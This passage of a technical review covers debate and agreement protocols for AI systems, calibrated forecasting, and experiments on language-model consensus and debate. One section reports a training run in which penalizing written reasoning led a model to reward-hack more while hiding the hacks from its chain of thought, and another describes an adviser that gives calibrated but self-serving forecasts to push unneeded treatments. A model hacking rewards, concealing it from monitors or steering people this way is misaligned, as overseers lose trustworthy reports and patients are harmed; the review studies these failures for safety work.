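One way to prevent obfuscation is to require complete arguments in which a person could judge every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impossible because a computation that is short when written for an AI system to judge may be far too long to write out in steps people can judge. A practical protocol can therefore explore only a small part of the full argument.

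Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, do this while changing who has to find the mistake. In their protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into q subclaims that together are supposed to settle it.
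3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They break that subclaim down in the same way. After d levels, a human judge decides the small claim that remains.

At each level, Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named and loses if it was wrong in the other. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The standard for judging Bob's probability is his probabilities at the next level or, at the end, the human's judgement.

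Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims that must all be true for her conclusion to hold, and both agents know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob reports a 90% probability for each subclaim and 0% for the conclusion. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know which of her subclaims was false.

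Hanson's observation about the standard protocol was that Alice can't predict whether Bob's next estimate will be higher or lower than hers. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's aim is that Alice can't predict the direction of his errors. He has to achieve this only against an Alice with limited computing power, whereas Aaronson's bounded agents had to satisfy an all-powerful referee. This makes his task much more manageable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob needs a circuit with at most on the order of

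q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

gates, each of which can consult Alice's own strategy. Here n is the length of the question and η is the extra reward that Bob is willing to let Alice gain. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

The same method lets Bob attack correct arguments. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still pretend that exactly one is false. Each of his probabilities is then off by only 0.1, but his verdict on the conclusion is completely wrong. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability and measure it with a constant K. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most Kp.

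They give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, where two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If he picks that quarter at random, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is always wrong, so K is 4. For a proof with q steps that must all hold, K is q, because Bob can doubt one step chosen at random, which makes each step wrong with probability 1/q and the conclusion always wrong.

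If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument, she earns an average reward of at least 1/K^(d+1) against any Bob. For every strategy of Alice's, some Bob can limit her average reward to at most 1/K^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus η. Her rewards therefore show whether training has produced correct answers.

Detecting the difference requires η to be smaller than 1/K^(d+1), so the bound on Bob's computation grows at least as fast as K^(2d+2). Writing out the whole argument takes about q^d small claims. For deep arguments, the proven bound is therefore smaller than this only if K² is smaller than q. If every step of a proof matters, K = q, and the bound exceeds the work of writing the proof out in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise expect to save computation only when K is far below q.

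The original preprint had a mistake in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, and a corrected version from July 2026 uses the probability that each subclaim is wrong by itself. The protocol's main limitation is still that it can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, so it rejects both. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but it means that an AI system could reach a true and important conclusion and have no way to establish it. The theorem also assumes that the human judge is right about the final claims, and it describes the best strategies in the game without showing that ordinary training would produce them.

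When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes was impressed by the formalization but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. That seems right for the physics arguments that caused the original concern, since many of them were long and depended on nearly every step.

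### Written reasoning under a penalty

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior, such as plans for reward hacking, where a model satisfies an automatic test without doing the task. If developers penalize such plans, a model can avoid the penalty either by dropping the plan or by no longer writing it down.

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this happened in a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent.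 The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. But this was one small experiment, and Google had to infer the hacks from features of the solutions.

Suppose the model hacked 1,000 times in a given number of tasks at the start, and that hacks rose by the same 26% as signs of hacking.

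| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

Someone who tracked only the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen from 1,000 cases to 390, when it had risen to 1,260. Counting the hacks that the model admitted would have been better but still misleading. Dividing the admitted hacks by 0.888 gives the right total at the start, but at the end it gives 902, which is 28% too low. Reading more transcripts wouldn't fix this, because the error is a bias that grew during training, in the direction that the penalty rewarded.

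Training that penalizes certain words favors whatever behavior avoids them, so a model can obscure its meaning without intending to deceive anyone. A reader can't tell from the result whether the model meant to hide something. Models may also be able to shape their reasoning deliberately. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini models generally have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's do.

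*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes mistakes at Anthropic similar to Google's. CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning. The paper warns that misleading reasoning can make deliberate misbehavior look accidental, and that later models could partly inherit the habit if developers start training them on earlier models' reasoning.

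This is a serious problem for any protocol that treats messages as honest but noisy, because the listener has to know how probable each message would be in each state. In Google's run, the probability that the model would mention a hack fell from about 89% to 64%. Nothing in the reasoning showed the change, and Google could measure it only by examining the solutions as well. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. That policy removes one known source of bias, but a model may still learn to leave things out for other reasons, so developers need evidence from outside the messages.

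## Agreement through calibrated predictions instead of Bayesian reasoning

The answers to many questions eventually become known. A hospital, for example, usually finds out which of its patients had a disease. These outcomes give agents evidence beyond the messages they exchange. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* shows how agents who have seen enough outcomes can agree without a common prior or Bayesian updating.

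Suppose Alice is a predictive model and Bob is a doctor. Alice was trained on data from far more patients than Bob has seen, but Bob notices things that are hard to enter into a database, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, Alice gives a probability of disease, Bob replies with his own, and they take turns until two successive forecasts are within ε of each other. They then learn the outcome y, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and move on to the next patient. Here, (ε,δ)-agreement means they come within ε of each other for all but a fraction δ of the patients. The patients need not come from any fixed distribution.

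### Conversation calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in 70% of the cases where they say 70%, and likewise for every other forecast. Conversation calibration also takes account of what the other agent has just said. Bob is perfectly conversation-calibrated if, for each of his turns and every pair of forecasts v′ and v,

the sum of (v − y) is 0 over all cases in which Alice said v′ and Bob replied v.

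In the cases where Alice says 0.6 and Bob replies 0.8, the event must happen 80% of the time. Alice's forecasts must meet the same condition given Bob's, except on her first turn, when he hasn't said anything yet.

Nobody can meet this condition exactly with limited data, so the full definition relaxes it in two ways. First, Bob sorts Alice's forecasts into buckets of width g and treats all forecasts in a bucket alike. Second, his replies in a bucket with n cases may be up to a distance f(n) from calibration, where distance is the smallest total change to the replies that would make them perfectly calibrated.

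A Bayesian's forecasts must be right on average given the entire conversation. The weaker condition, calibration, only requires forecasts to be right on average for each combination of a forecast and a reply in a given turn. If agents choose from ten possible forecasts, each turn has only 100 such combinations, while ten turns can produce ten billion different conversations. Bayesians who share a correct prior automatically meet the weaker condition, so the results also apply to them, even for a single question with no revealed outcomes.

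### Why disagreement reduces error

Consider the N cases in which Alice said v′ and Bob replied v. In each one,

(v′ − y)² − (v − y)² = (v′ − v)² + 2(v′ − v)(v − y).

The factor v′ − v is the same in all N cases, and calibration makes the (v − y) terms sum to 0. Bob's total squared error is therefore lower than Alice's by exactly N(v′ − v)². If v and v′ differ by more than ε, his reply reduces the squared error by an average of more than ε² per case.

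The table follows 100 patients through three forecasts. Alice opens with 0.6 for all of them, Bob replies, and Alice responds to his reply.

| Previous forecast | Reply | Cases | Cases with the disease | Squared error of previous forecast | Squared error of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, 0.6 | Bob, 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Alice, 0.6 | Bob, 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| Bob, 0.8 | Alice, 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
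| Bob, 0.4 | Alice, 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Bob, 0.4 | Alice, 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

In the first row, the gap is 0.2 and the error falls by 50 × 0.2² = 2. Over all 100 patients, the error falls from 24 to 20 with Bob's reply and to 17 with Alice's. They now agree about the 50 patients for whom both said 0.8, and they continue discussing the others.

As long as the agents disagree about more than a fraction δ of the patients, each message reduces the average squared error by more than δε². This average is always between 0 and 1, so they must agree within 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson's limit for ideal Bayesians is the same. When the agents are only approximately calibrated, the limit rises to 2/(δε²), provided they have seen enough cases.

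### Turning a predictor into a conversational one

An ordinary predictor maps what it sees to a single forecast and has no way to respond to a reply. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* converts it as follows:

1. Alice opens with the original predictor's forecast.
2. When Bob replies, she finds the bucket that contains his forecast.
3. She keeps a separate copy of a simple calibration routine for every combination of turn and bucket, and the matching copy supplies her next forecast.
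4. When the outcome arrives, she updates every copy she used for that patient.

The Almost-One-Step-Ahead routine picks its forecasts from a grid with spacing 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. For each grid value, it tracks a bias, which is the sum of (value − y) over the cases credited to that value, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. It finds two neighbouring values, the lower with a bias of at most 0 and the upper with a bias of at least 0, and forecasts either one. Such a pair always exists because the bias of the value 0 is never positive and the bias of the value 1 is never negative. The routine then credits the case to the upper value if the event happens and to the lower value if it doesn't.

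Each case therefore pushes a bias back towards 0 by at most 1, so no bias exceeds 1 in absolute value. These absolute values sum to at most √n + 1 over the grid. Each forecast is at most 1/√n from the value that got the credit, which adds at most √n in total. The distance to calibration is therefore at most 2√n + 1, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Each message requires only a lookup and a short search, whereas imitating a Bayesian requires an enormous sampling tree.

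The conversion can make Alice's forecasts less accurate, because after her opening forecast her copies use only Bob's last forecast and past outcomes, not what she knows about the patient. Suppose half the patients have the disease and Alice's original predictor is always right. Bob's predictor has also been converted, and his original model predicts 0.5 for everyone. For a patient with the disease, Alice opens with 1 and Bob replies with 0.5. Alice's copy for that bucket then predicts about 0.5, because half of the past patients in it had the disease. The two now agree, but Alice's average squared error has risen from 0 to about 0.25.

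This contradicts a corollary in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, which states that two converted predictors end up more accurate than either original. If Bob used his calibration copies from his first turn, he would repeat Alice's correct forecasts, but his own model would contribute nothing, and the example would work with the roles reversed. The main theorem is unaffected because it requires Bob to be conversation-calibrated from his first reply, so when he hears 1 from a predictor that is always right, he has to answer 1.

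### How many cases the agents need

The proof needs on the order of 1/(δ³ε⁶) cases, which is a billion at ε = δ = 0.1. With the proof's constants included, the number is (24/(δε²))³, or about 14 trillion. At a million patients a day, that would take about 38,000 years. The number is so large because the loss from calibration errors must be smaller than the guaranteed progress of 0.001 per message. To ensure this, the proof uses buckets only 1/24,000 wide, and each bucket needs many cases.

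This is an upper bound that holds even for adversarial outcomes, and a stable stream of patients should require far fewer. But the amount of data is still a serious obstacle for a person. Suppose Alice and Bob use ten possible forecasts and Bob speaks five times per patient. He then has 500 combinations of turn, forecast and reply to check. Checking one of them to within ten percentage points takes about 100 cases. Each patient provides a case for at most five combinations, one per turn, so checking them all takes at least 10,000 patients, or 200 working days at 50 patients a day. A computer could keep the records and correct his forecasts, but it would need just as many outcomes.

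The guarantee is also an average over cases. With δ = 0.1, the agents could disagree about every patient with a rare disease and still meet the guarantee. Some outcomes also never become known. If a doctor operates, nobody learns what would have happened without the operation. Nayebi's questions about honesty and privacy may have no outcome to record, in which case the method doesn't apply to them.

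### Several quantities, several agents and chosen actions

When the agents forecast d quantities at once, they can calibrate each one separately. The total squared error can then be as high as d, so *Tractable Agreement Protocols* gives an upper limit of order d/(δε²) messages. But if the forecast is a probability distribution over d outcomes, its total squared error is at most 2, so 2/(δε²) messages are enough for well-calibrated agents, whatever d is.

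Calibrating entire vectors of forecasts would be a stronger condition, but the number of possible vectors grows exponentially with d. According to *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (2026), a 2025 result showed that the data needed for calibrated distributions can grow only polynomially with d, at a fixed accuracy. For d separate yes-or-no outcomes, a related algorithm's guarantee still required exponentially many rounds.

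With n agents, one can act as a hub. The others calibrate to the hub's forecasts, and the hub calibrates to each of theirs separately, so it doesn't have to consider every combination of their forecasts. When everyone is within ε/2 of the hub, they are all within ε of one another. The proof supports a limit of about 4n²/(δε²) messages, rather than the published 4n/(δε²), because it guarantees a reduction in error only once per cycle of n messages. For ten agents and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 400,000 messages instead of 40,000.

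A doctor may also find it easier to name a treatment than to state probabilities. In this version, each agent announces only the action it considers best. Both use the same utility function, which scores each action between 0 and 1. Each agent's private forecasts must be right on average for every combination of its own action and the action the other agent has just named. If Bob thinks Alice's action is more than ε worse than his, switching to his raises the average utility by more than ε. Utility can't rise above 1, so about 1/(δε) messages are enough, or 100 at ε = δ = 0.1.

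The bound on the amount of data also falls, from a billion cases for numerical forecasts to about 320,000 for a yes-or-no outcome and two actions, ignoring constants in both. However, the published definition of agreement also requires Alice to accept Bob's action based on the forecast she made before hearing it. If Alice is the only one who objects, the switch may gain almost nothing, and the proof doesn't cover this case. The limit holds if the conversation ends as soon as the agent whose turn it is accepts the other's last action.

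### When agreement is also accurate

Calibrated agents can agree on a forecast that leaves out much of what they collectively know. In the earlier two-coin example, both agents say 1/2 and are perfectly calibrated, although together they know the answer. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions that rule out such failures.

They first require more of each agent. Alice has a set of rules for forecasting from her own evidence, such as all linear functions of a patient's test results, and Bob has his own set. Across all the cases with the same last forecast from the other agent and the same reply, none of the replying agent's rules may have a lower squared error than that reply. The copies that produce these forecasts must therefore use the agent's evidence on every turn, which fixes the weakness of the simpler conversion.

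The other requirement is called weak learning. Suppose that, on some collection of cases, a rule that uses both agents' evidence beats the best constant forecast by γ. Then some rule that uses only Alice's evidence, or only Bob's, must beat that forecast on the same cases by at least a smaller amount w(γ).

To see why this is enough, suppose a joint rule could do better on the cases in which both agents settled on 0.6. Weak learning then means that Alice or Bob could do somewhat better alone. But neither has a rule that improves on the forecasts they gave, so no joint rule can. The full proof allows for small gaps and errors. It also shows that a long enough conversation has a turn at which both agents' requirements nearly hold for the same forecasts, and that later turns don't make the forecasts much less accurate.

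Linear rules satisfy weak learning. A joint linear rule is the sum of a part that uses Alice's evidence and a part that uses Bob's, and if the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one of the parts must be too. A joint improvement of γ guarantees an individual improvement of at least γ²/(16C²), where C limits the size of each part. With C = 1, a joint improvement of 0.1 guarantees an individual improvement of only about 0.0006, so the agents must be able to detect very small improvements. In the two-coin example, no linear rule does better than always predicting 1/2, so the example is consistent with this guarantee. Weak learning would fail if the agents wanted to match a rule that checks whether the coins are the same, since neither coin helps by itself.

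Weak learning is also necessary. Whenever it fails, Collina and colleagues can construct cases where the agents' forecasts meet their individual requirements but a joint rule does better. They also show that conversation is sometimes essential even for linear rules. In one example, no combination of the two agents' best separate forecasts is as accurate as the best joint rule. For any shared prior, they prove that Bayesian agents who follow the protocol end up at least as accurate as the best linear rule of bounded size on their combined evidence.

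The proven rate of learning is extremely slow. With linear rules, the average excess error after T cases is of order T^(−1/56), ignoring other factors. At that rate, reducing the excess error to 0.1 would take 10⁵⁶ cases, each discussed for a million turns. For cases drawn from a fixed distribution, Collina and colleagues give a simpler algorithm that learns from past cases before the agents discuss new ones.

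Such problems may not require a long conversation. Bedaywi and colleagues proved that when weak learning holds, some protocol comes close to any achievable reward, and the number of bits it uses doesn't depend on how much the agents know. Their algorithm also works in some problems without weak learning, but it requires the joint distribution of the agents' observations, while calibrated agents need only outcomes.

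### Rounding and noise

Nayebi's table of agreement methods lists this one as not tolerant of noise. The published theorems don't cover messages that change in transit, but the proof can be adapted to small errors.

Suppose the channel adds noise to Alice's forecasts that has mean zero and standard deviation σ and doesn't depend on the patient. This noise raises the forecasts' average squared error by σ². Bob calibrates his replies to the forecasts he receives, so, as before, his replies have a lower average squared error than those forecasts, by the mean squared gap between the two. While he disagrees with the received forecasts in more than a fraction δ of cases, each of his replies still reduces the average squared error, relative to the forecasts Alice sent, by more than δε² − σ².

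Rounding has a similar effect. If Alice is calibrated and rounds her forecasts to the nearest multiple of h, their average squared error rises by at most h²/4. The table gives the resulting limits for ε = δ = 0.1, assuming perfect calibration.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Rounding with the same maximum cost | Added squared error per message | Limit on messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 1,000 |
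| 1 percentage point | Nearest 2 points | 0.0001 | 1,111 |
| 2 percentage points | Nearest 4 points | 0.0004 | 1,667 |
| 3 percentage points | Nearest 6 points | 0.0009 | 10,000 |
| 4 percentage points | Nearest 8 points | 0.0016 | No guarantee |

The method can therefore tolerate noise with a standard deviation of up to about three percentage points at this level of agreement. Aaronson's smoothing noise is far smaller. If the agents talk for long enough, the root-mean-square gap between their actual forecasts will also be at most about 2σ at some turn. For σ = 0.01, that is about two percentage points, compared with ten in Pawlowitsch and colleagues' bound, which allows for any kind of noise.

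A constant bias does even less harm. If the line adds 0.1 to everything Alice says, Bob hears 0.7 whenever she says 0.6, and he can learn from past outcomes how often the event happens when he hears 0.7. In the earlier example of the faulty instrument, no number of messages could remove an unknown bias, but here Bob can use the outcomes to correct for it. A bias that varies with the patient's condition can still mislead him.

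Rare but large errors do more damage to the guarantee. If the channel replaces a forecast with an arbitrary number, the squared error can rise by as much as 1, so at ε = δ = 0.1, replacing one message in a thousand is enough to cancel the guaranteed progress. Agents using such a channel would need interactive coding. But a corrupted message has little effect beyond the patient it concerns, so a calibrated agent recovers more easily than the Bayesian who permanently ruled out the true state after one flipped bit.

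### Advisers with other goals

Calibration limits how much an agent can lie, but the agent can still hide what it knows. Suppose 30 of 100 patients need a treatment, Alice knows which ones, and Bob has no information of his own. He treats anyone whose probability of needing it is at least 50%. If Alice were honest, he would treat 30 patients. But if her developer profits from every treatment, she can say 0.5 for the 30 who need it and for 30 who don't, and 0 for the other 40. Her forecasts are calibrated, since half of the first 60 need treatment, but Bob treats twice as many patients as he should. If he could recognize some of the patients who don't need treatment, his replies would separate them from the rest.

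Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) points out that earlier work on agreement protocols, including Nayebi's, assumes that agents cooperate and express their true beliefs. It extends the same kind of conversation to strategic agents with different goals.

*Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a person who must rely on an AI system without knowing whether it is aligned. A misaligned system can pass a check of its predictions against established data, such as the finding that a heart procedure works better in patients under 40, and still make harmful recommendations. The designer therefore has to decide how much information to give the system, since information that could improve an aligned system's recommendations could also help a misaligned one mislead. Calibration is a stricter check because it uses the outcome of every case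 and examines each level of forecast separately, but Alice's forecasts in the treatment example would pass it.

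## What experiments with language models and people show

If real agents behaved as the theory describes, they would agree after a few rounds, and nobody could predict which way they would change their minds. They might still agree on something inaccurate. Researchers have tested these predictions only loosely on language models and people, because the participants don't know one another's knowledge partitions, don't add noise with a known distribution and usually have no explicit common prior. Copies of one language model may start from similar beliefs, but *TRACE* (2026) points out that they only approximate a common prior.

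A short conversation also cannot exceed Aaronson's limit of 1,000 messages at ε = δ = 0.1, since four agents who talk for ten rounds send only 40. Comparing the participants with ideal agents on the same task is more informative, and it is often easy to work out what ideal agents would do.

### Agreeing on any number

In the simplest experiments, language models try to agree on a number when it doesn't matter which. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran 600 such games in groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. A game succeeded if two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all of them then held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

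All the agents were honest, but only 41.6% of the games succeeded. The larger model did much better than the smaller one (67.4% against 15.8%), and groups of 4 did better than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%). Warning the larger model that some agents might be malicious cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failed games ran out of time.

Ideal agents could finish in two rounds by all adopting the lowest starting number. The models had all the information they needed for this, but no shared rule for choosing a number. So we can infer little from the result about whether they can combine evidence.

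Agents agree more often when software applies part of a rule for them. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B in a similar game against faulty agents that pushed for extreme numbers. With two faulty agents, the honest ones agreed in zero to eight of ten trials, depending on the settings. When software trimmed the extreme proposals before the models saw them, the honest agents agreed in all ten trials at each of three settings.

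Even with no faulty agents, trimming six values from each end also raised agreement from six of ten trials to all ten. Trimming leaves each agent with only two or three values near the middle, so the agents have little left to disagree about. Anand and Pappas note that faulty agents could evade the filter by proposing values within the honest range. Both experiments used small open models, and neither tested a leading model of 2026.

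### Sharing facts and sharing estimates

In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) gave each agent different evidence and used much newer models, three versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5. Four copies of a model had to decide how many workers to assign to three roles. They could all compute the same baseline from a shared brief, and each also had one private fact about the coming week. They stated estimates for ten rounds without being asked to agree, and the group's decision was the median.

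Ideal agents could pool their private information by exchanging only numbers. Suppose the baseline for one role is 20 workers, and the agents open with estimates of 22, 23, 21 and 24. Everyone can infer that the private facts add 2, 3, 1 and 4 workers. If these effects add up, the answer is 30, and all four agents can state it in the second round. Averaging could never produce 30, because it is higher than every opening estimate.

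In a harder task, six agents held facts that overlapped or cancelled out, such as two descriptions of the same contract in different units. The table shows the groups after ten rounds, with 240 runs in each row. A group counts as accurate if its median answer is within one worker of the correct answer for every role, and as agreeing if its members' answers are within one worker of each other.

| Task and messages | Accurate | Agreeing | Both |
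|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up facts, numbers with explanations | 92.1% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Adding up facts, numbers only | 3.3% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Reconciling facts, numbers with explanations | 68.3% | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Reconciling facts, numbers only | 0.8% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 reached accurate agreement with numbers alone, in 8 of 40 runs on the easier task and 1 of 40 on the harder one. Gao requested low reasoning effort throughout, so the models might manage the inference if they reasoned for longer. Adding a fixed sentence without facts didn't help, which suggests that the explanations worked because of the facts they contained. Agents who state their facts disclose their evidence directly, so the runs with explanations don't test the standard protocol.

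Even with explanations, agreement took time. On the easier task, 37% of the groups were accurate and in agreement at round 2, compared with 92% at round 10. On the harder task, the share rose only from 31% to 38%. Success there depended most on the model: Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all 40 runs and Opus in 38, while none of the other four models succeeded in more than five. Of the 193 groups that were accurate at some point on the harder task, 37 later became inaccurate at least once.

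People also seem to use facts better than they use other people's conclusions. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Diverging Opinions* (2012), participants kept disagreeing even when they had enough information to agree. They gave too little weight to information that reached them through other people's actions, but not to information they saw directly. The paper suggests that they were too sceptical of other people's decision-making. Some scepticism is reasonable if others make mistakes, but the standard protocol does not allow for it because it assumes that everyone's estimates are exactly right given what they know.

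### Probabilities as messages

The experiment closest to the theory uses a chain of signs much like the one in Aaronson's slow example. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, consider a yes-or-no question for which the probability of "yes" is

1/2 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃,

where each b is +1 or −1 at random. Alice knows b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂. Suppose b₁ and b₃ are +1 and b₂ is −1. Alice says 0.70, Bob lowers this to 0.55, and Alice, who can now tell what b₂ is, lowers it to 0.45. If they announced only the answer they considered more likely, they would say "yes" three times, although "no" is more likely. This happens in a quarter of all cases.

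Shi and colleagues trained small neural networks to exchange either probabilities or answers in a five-round version of the problem. Networks that exchanged probabilities did as well as is theoretically possible, while those that exchanged answers stopped improving, as predicted. The training data served as the common prior, and there was enough of it for the networks to learn what each message meant.

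General-purpose language models did much worse. Shi and colleagues had pairs of agents solve 30 mazes, each 6 by 6 squares, with each agent seeing half of the squares. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, with four rounds of messages for each move. For three of the models, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move, and GPT-4.1-mini improved only slightly. But the success rate at least doubled for every model when a small network, trained on 100 other mazes, corrected each stated probability using the previous message.

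This supports the idea that calibrated messages are more useful, but part of the gain came simply from the correct move being down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with a 50–50 split between down and right worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction was slightly better.

The correction also takes little compute, because it needs only one response per message. Estimating a model's probabilities from ten responses was no better. Sending the other agent the whole response, including the reasoning, reduced success to almost zero for the two models tested, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it saw all the squares. Explanations helped in Gao's experiment but not in this one, perhaps because a maze is harder to put into words than a staffing fact.

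Agents can report accurate probabilities and still leave out information needed for the right answer, as the example of the two coins showed. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, confirmed this with a practical version of the problem, in which one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. Both sizes of Qwen3.5 reported exactly the right probabilities of a match. A fixed formula that combined these reports gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the specifications was right in all 60. The agents reported only once, so the experiment doesn't show what further rounds would have added.

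Chu and Shen also tested limited computation separately from limited communication. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, compressed table of 1,024 entries and asked it to look up one. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word), it succeeded in 22 of 25 cases. With the same message and eight times as many tokens allowed, it succeeded in all 25.

### Debates that end in agreement

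In a typical debate between language models, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. The group's answer is the one most agents give. Three studies have compared this answer with a vote taken before the debate.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested groups of five on seven sets of questions. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, mixed strong and weak models in groups of three. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o.

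| Study and group | Debate rounds | Accuracy of vote before debate | Accuracy of vote after debate | Cost compared with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, five Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 76.9% | 73.8% | 3 times the model calls |
| Same group | 5 | 76.9% | 70.5% | 6 times the model calls |
| Choi and colleagues, five Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 72.4% | 69.3% | 3 times the model calls |
| Wynn and colleagues, one Llama-3.1-8B and two Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 2 | 40.0% | 28.0% | 3 times the model calls |
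| Wynn and colleagues, one GPT-4o-mini, one Llama and one Mistral, general knowledge | 2 | 57.8% | 63.4% | 3 times the model calls |
| Hao and colleagues, five GPT-4o | 1 | 76.2% | 77.4% | Twice the tokens |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In Choi and colleagues' Qwen group, two rounds of debate cut accuracy in arithmetic from 99% to 76%, but average accuracy on the other six sets of questions hardly changed. Wynn and colleagues tried ten groups on three subjects, and accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. All ten groups got worse at common-sense questions, while six got better at school mathematics.

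Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which an agent treats other agents' answers as extra votes. Suppose every agent gives the correct answer with probability 60%, and one agent's belief amounts to six votes for that answer and four against. If it reads five answers, on average three will be correct and two wrong, which brings it to nine correct votes out of 15, still 60%. A single debate can push the agent either way, but on average it doesn't get closer to the truth. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents also stayed roughly flat from round to round.

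This resembles Hanson's observation that a Bayesian can't predict which way a listener will move, but it implies something different. Suppose Bob starts at 50% and expects evidence that is equally likely to move him to 80% or 20%. He can't predict the direction, but if he is calibrated, the average probability he gives to the true answer will rise from 50% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Agents whose accuracy stays flat are therefore learning almost nothing from one another, which isn't surprising when they are copies of one model that have all read the same question.

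Hao and colleagues measured how much of the change was due to the other agents. They took the 1,040 questions on which the five copies disagreed and had each copy answer again under three conditions: with no new information, after seeing the others' answers, or after seeing their answers and reasons. With no new information, 37% of the answers changed, and individual accuracy on these questions rose from 36.9% to 42.2%. With answers and reasons, it rose to 45.9%. Over all 4,900 questions, rethinking alone gave exactly the same group accuracy as a full debate, which used 57% more tokens.

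Of the agents that kept their answer when rethinking alone, 29% switched to another agent's answer after seeing only the other agents' answers. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. The switches show conformity in the sense that the agents had seen no new reasons, though following others can be sensible if the others are usually right.

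Seeing reasons didn't make agents much better at judging when to switch. Another 487 agents kept their answers when they saw only other agents' answers but switched once they saw reasons. Of these switches, 146 replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and 166 did the reverse. Agents that start out right have more chances to go wrong, so Hao and colleagues also compared rates, adjusting for how many others had given the agent's original answer. With reasons available, initially wrong agents that could see a correct answer adopted it 40% of the time, and initially right agents switched to a wrong one 32% of the time.

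The number of supporters an answer had made a much greater difference. When Hao and colleagues chose the four answers that an agent saw, its accuracy was 14% if one of them was correct, 61% if two were and 89% if three were. Wynn and colleagues likewise found that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when nobody else had given it. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't reduce this tendency.

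All of these debates used models from 2023 or 2024, except for some checks by Hao and colleagues on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. When rethinking alone, DeepSeek changed 12% of its answers and Qwen changed 74%, so the exact rates for GPT-4o probably don't carry over to other models.

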